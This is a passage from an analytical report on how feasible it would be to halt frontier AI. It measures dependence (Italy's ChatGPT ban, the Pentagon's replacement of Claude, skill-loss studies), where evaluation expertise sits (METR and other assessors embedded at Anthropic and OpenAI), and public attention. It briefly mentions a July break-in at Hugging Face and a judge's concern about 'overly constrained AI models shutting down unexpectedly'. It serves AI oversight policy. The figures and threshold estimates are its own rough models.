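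Italy provided a longer test when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from the end of March 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) used activity on the code-sharing site GitHub to compare the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered.

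The two-day recovery may not be a true substitution time, because Kreitmeir and Raschky also found a jump in the use of tools for getting round internet blocks, so some of the programmers probably went back to ChatGPT. Recovery through evasion is evidence of how well the halt was enforced, not of whether people could cope without the system. The result also dates from early 2023, when programmers had been using ChatGPT for four months, mostly by pasting code in and out of a chat window.

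Users' reactions to retired models show a kind of loss that output figures don't measure. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested that they had lost a companion or a familiar collaborator. OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

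GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o on most measures of work, so the restored share for drafting or coding would have been 1 or more on the first day. But the replacement restored little for someone attached to GPT-4o itself. The drop in GPT-4o's use to 0.1% of ChatGPT's users suggests that time and a choice of models led nearly everyone to switch, although 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people. The protests are weak evidence of how deeply people depended on GPT-4o, because those who complained loudest may have lost no more than others who said nothing. They are better evidence of who would organise against a halt.

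### Exit plans and regulators' data

Banks already have to do something like the four steps. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for any outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. They must identify alternatives, write a plan for moving to them, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. They also keep a register of their contracts, which for these services records how easily the firm could replace the supplier, whether an exit plan exists, whether the firm could take the work back in-house and what effect stopping the service would have.

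An investigator with access to those registers would have most of the data needed to measure the banking sector's dependence, including the firms' own estimates of the weights and restored shares. No comparable rule requires hospitals or tax offices to record the same information.

The estimates in the registers are probably optimistic unless the bank has tested its plan, because a bank has no reason to tell its supervisor that it couldn't cope. The plans also assume that one supplier fails while the rest of the market carries on. If forty banks name the same second supplier, each plan may work alone but fail when all the banks switch in the same week, because the supplier can't take on forty new customers at once. If a halt stopped every frontier model, only the entry about taking work back in-house would be useful.

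Financial regulators have begun to look for this kind of concentration across firms. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that authorities were mostly at an early stage in monitoring AI adoption and struggled with gaps in their data. It paid particular attention to banks' reliance on a small number of AI suppliers. Officials can use data on shared suppliers to see how many banks an order against one company would affect at once. Such data is less useful for measuring how deeply each bank depends on AI, because many banks could share a supplier for work they could easily do without.

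### Whether people can still do the work

People may get worse at a job when AI does more of it, and the share of the work they could take back after a shutdown will then be lower than they remember. *The enrichment paradox* brings together four measurements of this loss of skill.

| People | Tool | Period of use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | GPT-4 with no restrictions | Four 90-minute sessions | Scored 17% lower than a comparison group on an exam without AI |
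| 19 experienced endoscopists | AI that helps find growths during a colonoscopy | 12 weeks | Detection rate without AI fell by 21% |
| Drivers | Satellite navigation | Three years | Heavier use went with a steeper decline in spatial memory (a correlation of −0.68) |
| Airline pilots | Autopilot | A career | 38% failed basic tests of situational awareness in a simulator |

The endoscopy result, which Budzyń and colleagues published in 2025, is the closest to a halt because the doctors had worked with AI and then worked without it. Before AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in about 28% of colonoscopies. After it arrived, the rate was about 22% in the colonoscopies they did without it. In the formula, this puts the restored share for that job at about 0.79 in the first days of a halt, or lower if the AI had raised detection above its old level. The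 study compared two periods rather than randomly chosen groups, so something else may have changed between the periods.

In the student experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), some students used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers, and their exam scores didn't fall. Two schools with identical adoption figures could therefore have different restored shares because they set up the software differently. The setup is easy to check and worth recording beside each activity on the list.

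*The enrichment paradox* goes on to build a mathematical model from these results. It follows two quantities between 0 and 1: H, the skill people have, and D, the share of the work they hand to AI. Skill changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part, learning, depends on a learning rate α, the skill people already have and the work they still do themselves. The small number ε, set at 0.01, stands for what people could relearn from nothing through teaching. The second part is forgetting, at a rate β that applies to the work they have handed over. In a second equation, delegation grows whenever the AI's ability, K, exceeds people's own, and it grows faster when others are delegating too.

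In simulations of 100 people, skill stays above 0.80 while K is below 0.80, then drops to about 0.59 when K reaches 0.85 and to 0.16 at 0.90. The paper puts the critical threshold at about 0.85. On its scale, which compares AI exam scores with those of human experts, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023.

Each assumption is reasonable, but the data can't support a threshold. For each of the four fields, the model fits one unknown forgetting rate to one observed figure, so a fit was guaranteed. Some of the conversions used to produce those figures are also questionable. The paper reads the navigation study's correlation of −0.68 as a 30% decline, although a correlation measures how closely two things move together, not how far either has moved. It treats 38% of pilots failing a test as a 38% loss of ability. The model also fits school mathematics scores in 15 countries well with few parameters,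 but many other things happened to schools between 2003 and 2022. The paper describes the threshold as a hypothesis and lists slow recovery after AI's removal among its untested predictions.

Recovery matters most for a halt, and the model's prediction that it would take centuries relies on a rate that holds only at the very start. The paper uses a recovery rate of α × ε for people with almost no skill, a hundred times slower than α alone. But a halt sets D to zero, so the equation becomes dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H), and every bit of skill regained speeds up the rest of the recovery. Solving it gives about 4.6/α to get from no skill to half of full skill, rather than 100/α. The paper's own sensitivity test is consistent with this, since making ε 25 times larger shortened recovery by a factor of only 2.8.

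The answer in years therefore depends on the learning rate. The paper's estimate from the school scores, 0.013, would still mean about 350 years if the rate is per year. But children learn school mathematics from nothing in about a decade, so trained adults are unlikely to need centuries to relearn a job. Researchers could get a much better estimate by taking AI away from the endoscopists for six months and recording their detection rate each week.

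The paper's advice to hold "fire drills" does not depend on a threshold. In the simulations, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised skill from 0.16 to 0.31 when K was 0.9. These numbers are unreliable, but regular practice probably slows the loss of skill.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

In 2026 the US military replaced, on a deadline, a frontier model that it had built into its daily work. This is the closest thing so far to a full-scale test of substitution time.

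Claude was the first model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to an Anthropic spokesperson in Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026). The military used it for research and intelligence analysis. It was also part of the Maven Smart System, the data company Palantir's platform for sorting and analysing intelligence. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

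On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the same day that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, which could stop military vendors from working with it (O'Brien and Toropin 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology*). Most agencies had to stop using the products at once (Werner 2026, *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Anthropic Ties Over Dispute on Military Use*), but Trump also announced a six-month phase-out (WBHM, *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*), and Hegseth said in his announcement that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon in the meantime. The Pentagon sent the company formal notice, "effective immediately", in the first week of March (Fortune 2026), which is why some accounts date the designation to March.

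Within days, ten defence start-ups backed by one investment firm had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Replacing it in classified systems took much longer. In June, more than three months into the six-month period, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

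The six months ran out at the end of August with the work unfinished. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that "about 90%" had moved, that the Maven work had moved months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. That article puts the delay at about two months, although 5 October is only about five weeks after the end of August, and attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) complains that nobody had explained the delay.

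The courts gave contradictory answers in the meantime, but these are unlikely to have caused the delay. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked key measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August, exactly six months after the order. She found that the blacklisting was unlawful retaliation for protected speech and that Anthropic had not had a fair chance to respond. She also held that a law aimed at sabotage and tampering didn't cover a vendor that openly insisted on contract terms. Her ruling still left the Pentagon free to change suppliers (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*), and Anthropic had never asked for a right to keep the contract.

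On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Judge Gregory Katsas, in his majority opinion, took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" could make military operations fail. Here, deep dependence on a system was used as a reason to remove its supplier. Judge Lin had described the restrictions as purely contractual, with no technical means for Anthropic to enforce them after deployment. The two judges differed on who could switch off a system the military relied on.

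If Michael's 90% is a share of the work and every part counts equally, the Pentagon still had roughly a tenth of the work on Claude 195 days after the order, and at least as much at the six-month deadline. Cutting Claude off at the deadline would then have produced a loss of at least 0.10, not counting any activity that relied on the unfinished part. Moving all the work off Claude took up to 220 days from the order, a little over seven months.

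Those numbers come from an official with strong reason to describe the move as a success. Michael also told reporters that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. Shyam Sankar, technology chief at Palantir, which sells the platform, said in October that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Neither man mentioned a test that outsiders could check. It is still plausible that the move caused little disruption, because Claude kept running until each replacement was ready. For the same reason, the case can't show what would have happened if Claude had stopped overnight in February.

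Other AI models took over the work, so the removal measured only the Pentagon's dependence on one supplier. Its dependence on AI as a whole probably grew. The Pentagon expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI during the same months, and Michael called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". Buying several models makes it easier to drop any one of them, so the next removal of a single supplier should take less than seven months. But it doesn't help a government stop using frontier models altogether, and the staff who moved from Claude to ChatGPT have had no practice working without either.

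Palantir still works with Anthropic, according to *Palantir CTO says he doesn't regret working with Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), although Hegseth had said in February that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic's tool in its own systems, but it didn't remove the tool from its contractors' other work.

### Readings for the three example halts

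These readings apply to the United States in December 2026, for the deadlines and substitutes in each specification.

| Halt | What could replace the system | Loss at the deadline | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-model halt, same day | Older models and competitors' models | Close to 0 | The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Government halt, six months | Other companies' models | About 0.1, falling to 0 about five weeks later | The Pentagon's removal of Claude |
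| National halt, thirty days | Staff and ordinary software | Unknown, probably large | Skill-loss studies and Italy's ban on ChatGPT |

The first reading is the safest, though it would hold for only a few weeks after a release.

The second is based on one department. Replacing a system may be unusually hard in defence, because each replacement needs approval for classified use, or unusually easy, because the Pentagon has money and suppliers competing to serve it. The civilian agencies that had to stop in February would be a valuable comparison because they had no phase-out. Their records would show how much loss the Pentagon avoided by having six months, but nobody seems to have published an account of what the agencies lost.

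The third entry should be a wide range. The endoscopists kept about four-fifths of their earlier detection rate, but they had used AI for only twelve weeks, on a task they already knew well. A firm that has let an agent write its software for two years, and has hired accordingly, might restore very little in thirty days. Week-long trials without AI in a few dozen important activities would narrow the range. They would probably understate the loss, because everyone outside the trial would still have AI. A tax office working by hand, for example, could still call a software supplier that was using AI.

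## Measuring who holds the expertise to judge it

A tax office can find out what it would lose without an AI model by switching the model off for a weekend. But to judge whether the model is dangerous enough to justify that loss, it needs people who can test a frontier model and interpret the results. Many of them work for the companies that build the models.

A regulator without such people depends on the maker for evidence. It hears of a problem only after the maker has noticed it, judged it serious and chosen to report it. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by a factor of less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which Anthropic showed to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought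 the true figure might plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

On 5 November METR published a *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A regulator with only the public report would have learned of that possibility almost four months after 15 July.

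Testing only finished products causes a similar delay. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Tests on the final version could not have caught the July break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development.

Relying on the maker also makes a halt harder to defend in court. A judge will usually want to know what evidence the regulator had when it acted. If that evidence is the company's own test results, the regulator has to convince the judge that they prove something the company denies, while the engineers who ran the tests argue the opposite. After the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the only detailed public technical account came from Anthropic.

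Political scientists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery if officials hear only the industry's account of the facts for years. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned academic capture, in which companies shape research through funding and jobs, and nine mentioned control over information. These are opinions about how influence works, and they don't show how much any policy changed. But academic capture and control over information could both leave a regulator without independent experts to consult.

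### Scarcity, concentration and industry money

"AI expertise is concentrated" can mean that there are few experts, that a few employers have hired most of them, or that the industry pays them. Three invented countries show the difference.

| | Experts | Employers | Experts with no financial tie to a developer | The regulator's difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 40 | 40 small institutes | All | Everyone is busy |
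| Country B | 4,000 | 4 public laboratories | All | Four directors decide who may speak |
| Country C | 4,000 | 400 universities and consultancies | None | Everyone has a funder to please |

Training more people would help country A, but in country C it would only produce more experts who depend on developers, unless somebody else paid them.

### Turning a list of experts into a reading

The investigator first has to decide who counts as an expert, which depends on the reason for the shutdown. Judging whether a model can carry out a cyberattack takes skill in machine learning and security. Doctors can judge whether it gives dangerous medical advice without knowing how the developer trained it. Even for the same model, experts on harm to patients are therefore much more widely spread than experts on hacking.

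Suppose a country has 100 people who could test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. One developer employs 50 and another 20. A university employs 20, and a public testing institute employs 10. The standard concentration index is the sum of the squared shares:

0.5² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.34

The index is 1 if all the experts have the same employer and approaches 0 as they spread over more employers. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized employers that would produce the same index, in this case about three.

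The next measure is the share of experts with no financial tie to a developer. This appears to be 30%, the university and the institute together, but it drops to 10% if the university team depends on grants from the larger developer. The index stays at 0.34 because it groups people by employer. Grouping them by who pays for their work gives shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and raises the index to 0.54. Both versions are worth calculating, since a large gap between them shows that industry money reaches people who look independent. The list of ties should include consulting fees, company stock and free computing, each recorded separately because they differ so much in size.

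The remaining measures are how many staff at public bodies can run an evaluation themselves, how their pay compares with that of people doing similar work at a developer, and how many people move between regulator and industry each year. Arrivals and departures need separate counts, because an official who used to work at a developer knows where to look for problems, while one who hopes to work there next year has a reason to be lenient.

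Staff numbers can also hide a loss of skill. *Who Can Change Course?* proposes an equation for the capability that an institution keeps:

dC/dt = χI − D

For a testing institute, C could be the number of people who can run an evaluation unaided, I the number of recruits a year, χ the fraction of recruits who learn to do so, and D the number of capable people lost each year. If an institute recruits 40 people, 60% of them learn the job and 30 skilled staff leave, it ends the year with ten more employees but six fewer people who can do the work. *Who Can Change Course?* doesn't estimate these quantities for any country.

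### Where the experts work

Nobody appears to have calculated the index for frontier AI, but new AI PhDs have clearly shifted toward industry. Stanford University's AI Index found that new AI PhDs from North American universities split about evenly between industry and academia in 2011. By 2022, about 71% went to industry and 20% to academia. Government has typically taken about 1% or less.

The UK's AI Security Institute is probably the strongest public testing body. In 2025 it had a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, but many of them wrote guidance or ran programmes instead of testing models. In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the body that is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. All three may have grown since.

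The companies have far more money. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic said that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That is about $200 million a year each, more than double the UK institute's 2025 budget. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it would lose work in a national halt. Anthropic acknowledged that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

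It is harder to find out what happens to expertise inside governments. *Who Can Change Course?* reports $285.9 billion of private investment in American AI in 2025, but lists as "unassessed" whether US public bodies keep their expertise after a project ends or a supplier changes. Its 72 sources were chosen deliberately and are mostly in English, so better records may exist elsewhere.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

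In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside assessors work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. METR's terms at Anthropic differ a good deal from those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

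| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk team has | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and selected internal tests |
| Payment | None, though Anthropic supplies free use of its models | None, though OpenAI covers computing costs |
| What the company can have removed | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
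| Other limits on publishing | No veto for Anthropic | No results on internal-only models |
| What the assessor may disclose | Whether it thinks the redactions are justified | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo Research's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI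 replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the scheme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

METR had much better access at Anthropic, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of what remained, reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, and would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. A halt might be hard to justify if the figure were 1.3 but urgent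 if it were 3, so a court would want to examine the evidence behind the range.

The redaction terms are also less settled than the October announcement suggests. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes Anthropic as limiting redactions to "narrow" categories defined in advance. Three weeks later, METR reported that Anthropic had been entitled to redact *any* non-public information from the assessment. METR had started work in August, which may explain the difference. Either way, METR was at least free to disclose that important evidence was missing.

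Whether METR counts as independent depends on which ties the investigator includes. It takes no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), and some of its money comes from public bodies such as the UK's institute. A measure of financial ties would therefore put METR's staff in the untied group. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to AI company employees, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these would have to withdraw from an audit, that METR is too small, and that Anthropic can revoke its access.

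The published findings were less reassuring than Anthropic's own public report, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly. The point about revocable access is harder to answer, because an assessor who needs the company's permission to work has something to lose by upsetting it, even if the company pays nothing. An investigator should therefore record who can end the access as well as who pays. METR also works with OpenAI, partners with the UK's institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so several sources of advice that seem separate rely on the same small group of people.

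### The thirty-day test

Shares and budgets are indirect measures. A more direct test is whether the state could obtain an independent written risk assessment of the system within thirty days from people with access to it. To pass, the state itself must be able to ask the question and read the whole answer. The assessors must have no financial tie to the developer, and the developer must be unable to refuse them access.

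Recent assessments suggest that thirty days is a tight deadline. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and roughly fifteen interviews, and was published 85 days after it started. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work at OpenAI for four months. The most encouraging precedent is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a four-week assessment window. It came out in May, about two months after the window closed, but a government could have asked for a private summary sooner, and a narrow question takes less time to answer than a general one.

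All of these companies had agreed to take part, so the assessments can't show what would happen if one refused. The EU has the best legal position because its AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do it, demand access, and fine companies that refuse. The British and American bodies have relied mainly on voluntary agreements.

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined a week later because the missing material could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December and arguing that a reason not to publish something is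 not a reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee. This seems right, unless Anthropic expects the committee to leak the material.

### Whether the evidence reaches someone who can act

A state can have good experts and still fail to use what they know. *Who Can Change Course?* calls the missing ability collective learning capacity and divides it into five conditions. Institutions must:

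- recognise and retain relevant knowledge
- pass it on to other institutions
- protect people who raise a serious challenge
- have someone with the authority to order a correction
- keep a workable alternative available

A failure at any of these points can waste the expertise. For example, a company's ethics staff may see a risk clearly but have no say in the decision and jeopardize their careers by raising it. An advisory panel may write an excellent report that never reaches the people who control the contract.

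METR has seen the evidence at Anthropic but has no power to order anything, and Byrne's committee, which can question ministers, hasn't seen it. At OpenAI, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee oversees the company but belongs to the organisation whose product is in question, and no government is on the list of recipients.

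An investigator can measure this by picking a past warning and tracing who first recorded it, who received it, whether anyone with authority had to reply, and what changed. *Who Can Change Course?* found no matched American records that followed a challenge through to a completed correction. It treats the question as open, because missing records don't prove that no corrections took place. It also warns that a cancelled deployment proves little by itself, since a budget cut may have caused it. A decision to keep the system can count as a success if officials considered the warning and gave reasons that others can review.

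### When one expert body is an advantage

High concentration does not always reduce halt capacity. Suppose a public institute employs 80 of a country's 100 experts and four developers employ five each. The index is 0.65, almost twice the 0.34 in the earlier example, yet 80% of the experts have no tie to a developer. A minister there can get one clear answer quickly. The developers would also struggle to find enough rival experts to make the science look unsettled.

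The index can mislead if used alone, so anyone reporting it should always name the largest employer and give the share of experts without ties. The public body's other duties also matter, which is one reason the transfer of US pesticide regulation from the Department of Agriculture to the Environmental Protection Agency is relevant to DDT.

When a country relies on a single public body for advice, few people outside that body can catch its mistakes, which is how Robert Kehoe's limit for lead exposure survived for so long. A government that favours the industry can also cut the body's budget or replace its director, and the country then loses most of its independent advice at once. Germany's independent nuclear experts, by contrast, didn't all depend on the state. The best arrangement for keeping a shutdown possible is probably a strong public institute with enough outside experts to check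 it.

### Readings for the three example halts

The new-model halt has a same-day deadline, so the US government would need to start its assessment before release. It has requested voluntary access up to thirty days before release, which is just about enough time. The reading is therefore fair for developers that cooperate and poor for any that don't.

Expertise about dangerous abilities matters least for the government halt. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about contract terms, so nobody had to prove that Claude was unsafe. The department did need people who understood its own systems well enough to replace the model, but it already had them or could hire them.

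A national halt scores worst on this measure. Officials would have to show that a whole class of models was dangerous, using evidence from several competing companies. The most detailed outside assessment so far covers only one of those companies and took nearly three months, and its public version omits most of the key evidence.

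## Measuring public attention to the risk

Officials with good evidence against an AI system may still avoid a fight with the people who would lose from a halt, unless voters give them a reason to take it on. In a September 2026 POLITICO poll, 48% of American adults agreed that AI was "good enough" and that developers should pause (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). That same month, 1% of respondents in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* named the advance of computers and technology as the country's most important problem.

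The 48% measures opinion and the 1% measures how important people consider the issue, so a senator who votes against a pause probably has little to fear at the next election.

### How attention fades, and who wins without it

The economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in 1972, using pollution as his main example. At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people demand a solution. Next they learn what the solution would cost, and many lose interest. For a long time afterward, the issue gets more attention than it did at the start but much less than at its peak. The agencies and laws created at the peak often survive.

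Downs thought an issue was most likely to go through this cycle if most people did not suffer from it directly, if the arrangements that caused it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it stopped being exciting. The first two conditions fit the risk of an AI catastrophe well, but the third fits less well because new models and incidents keep arriving. Support for a halt is most at risk at the stage when people learn what they would have to give up, and it will probably fall further the more the society depends on the system.

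*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by the political scientist Pepper Culpepper, compares the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Few voters cared about these rules, and company managers usually got the ones they wanted. Managers had lobbyists and seats on the committees that drafted the rules, and politicians and journalists deferred to their expertise. Managers found it harder to control executive pay, which angers voters. If Culpepper is right, a company's control of expertise helps it most when the public pays little attention, so a country with few independent experts and little public interest is worse off than either measure alone would suggest.

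Culpepper's cases concern corporate governance, where lives are not at stake, so the finding may not carry over fully to safety. Public attention also gives a company's opponents only an opportunity. Somebody still has to turn that attention into a demand that an official can accept or refuse. An investigator should therefore measure the level of attention, how fast it fades, and whether any organisation is using it to make a specific demand.

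Gallup has a good example of fading. After the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, 55% of voters rated gun policy as extremely important to their vote. Four months later the figure had fallen by 17 points, as Gallup (2022) found. A simple way to describe such a fall is

A(t) = B + (P − B) × ½^(t/h)

where A(t) is attention after t months, P is the peak, B is the issue's usual level and h is the half-life, the time in which the extra attention halves. If the usual level were 30%, the extra attention would have dropped from 25 points to 8, a half-life of about 2.4 months. After seven months, which is how long the Pentagon took to remove Claude, only about 3 of the 25 points would be left.

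The half-life depends heavily on B, which is a guess in this example, and would be 7.5 months if B were zero. Boredom may not explain the fall in attention, because Congress passed a gun law that June and some voters may have felt that it had dealt with the problem. The more useful lesson is that Congress acted within weeks, while attention was still high. A halt that needs legislation has a similarly short time to pass, and a halt with a long deadline has to survive after attention falls.

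### Instruments

| Instrument | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| "Most important problem" question | What people think of without prompting | Issues that come second or third for many people |
| Forced ranking | Which issues win when people can choose only a few | Any issue that the pollster left off the list |
| Importance rating | How much people say they care about one issue | Competition, because people can rate everything as important |
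| Media count | How much space editors give an issue | Whether readers care, and whether the story is about risk |
| Search data | When curiosity rises and falls | Why people are searching |
| Votes | What people do when they have a real choice | Which of a candidate's many positions won the vote |
| Protests | How much effort committed people will make | Everyone who stays at home |

AI can look like a leading issue or hardly an issue at all, depending on the survey. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of American voters call it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Voters could say this without ranking AI above any other issue. In April, Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff for *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) to pick the three issues that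 would matter most to voters in November, and 6% picked AI or data centres while 93% picked inflation. This measures what staff believe about voters, but those beliefs probably affect what the members of Congress they work for do.

Gallup's open question is the strictest of the three. It may also undercount AI, because someone who fears losing a job to a chatbot might answer "unemployment". A score of 1% does not always mean that an issue is politically weak. In September 2026 abortion and climate change also stood at 1%, and guns were below half a percent. Each of these issues can still lose a politician an election, partly because each has organisations that spent decades learning to punish politicians. The Gallup figure should therefore be read alongside a count of such organisations.

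Media counts and search data are available daily, so they are better than a monthly poll for measuring how public attention fades. When the subject is AI, both need filtering, because many articles about Anthropic concern its products or shares, and most people who search for "ChatGPT" presumably want to use it. A better media count would include only articles that mention both a harm and a government decision about it.

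### How wording changes the answer

Americans' support for a pause varies widely with the alternatives pollsters offer. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, asked about an immediate pause until developers prove safety. Fox News asked people to choose between careful and fast development. POLITICO made people choose between pausing and continuing. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave four options about the pace of development.

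| Poll | What people could choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| POLITICO, September 2026 | Pause because AI is good enough, or continue for the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
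| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options, including stopping and slowing down | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

The last two polls came out two weeks apart, so a change of mind is unlikely to explain the gap between 48% and 30%. Many people seem to want development to slow down, and they choose a pause if the only alternative is to carry on as before. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also concluded that month that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters of adults also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so over a third of adults must have supported both that and an immediate pause, which suggests that many people haven't settled on a policy.

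Offering a middle option has a similar effect. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, 53% chose harm. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a survey that also offered "equal amounts of harm and good", and 52% chose that while 39% chose harm.

The same poll result can be reported differently. The firm Public First ran the POLITICO poll online from 13 to 15 September, surveying 2,064 adults with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Of the respondents, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The total is 63%, which The Express Tribune rounded up to "about two-thirds" and Klaassen and Frazier rounded down to six in ten.

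A bigger difficulty for measuring halt capacity is that these questions are about AI development rather than the systems people already use. Harbath found that 53% of voters use an AI tool at least once a week. Some of them might support pausing the next model but strongly oppose losing the current one. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, is slightly more relevant. It found that voters want companies to build the most powerful systems only if people can shut them down, though voters could want that safeguard without wanting the government to use it. A better question would specify the system, the time period and what the respondent would lose: "Would you support withdrawing this model for a year if your employer had to manage without it?" A follow-up could ask whether the person would vote against a candidate who disagreed.

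### Before and after the Hugging Face break-in

The available measures of public attention barely changed after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, even though it was the kind of dramatic event that could have started Downs's cycle.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
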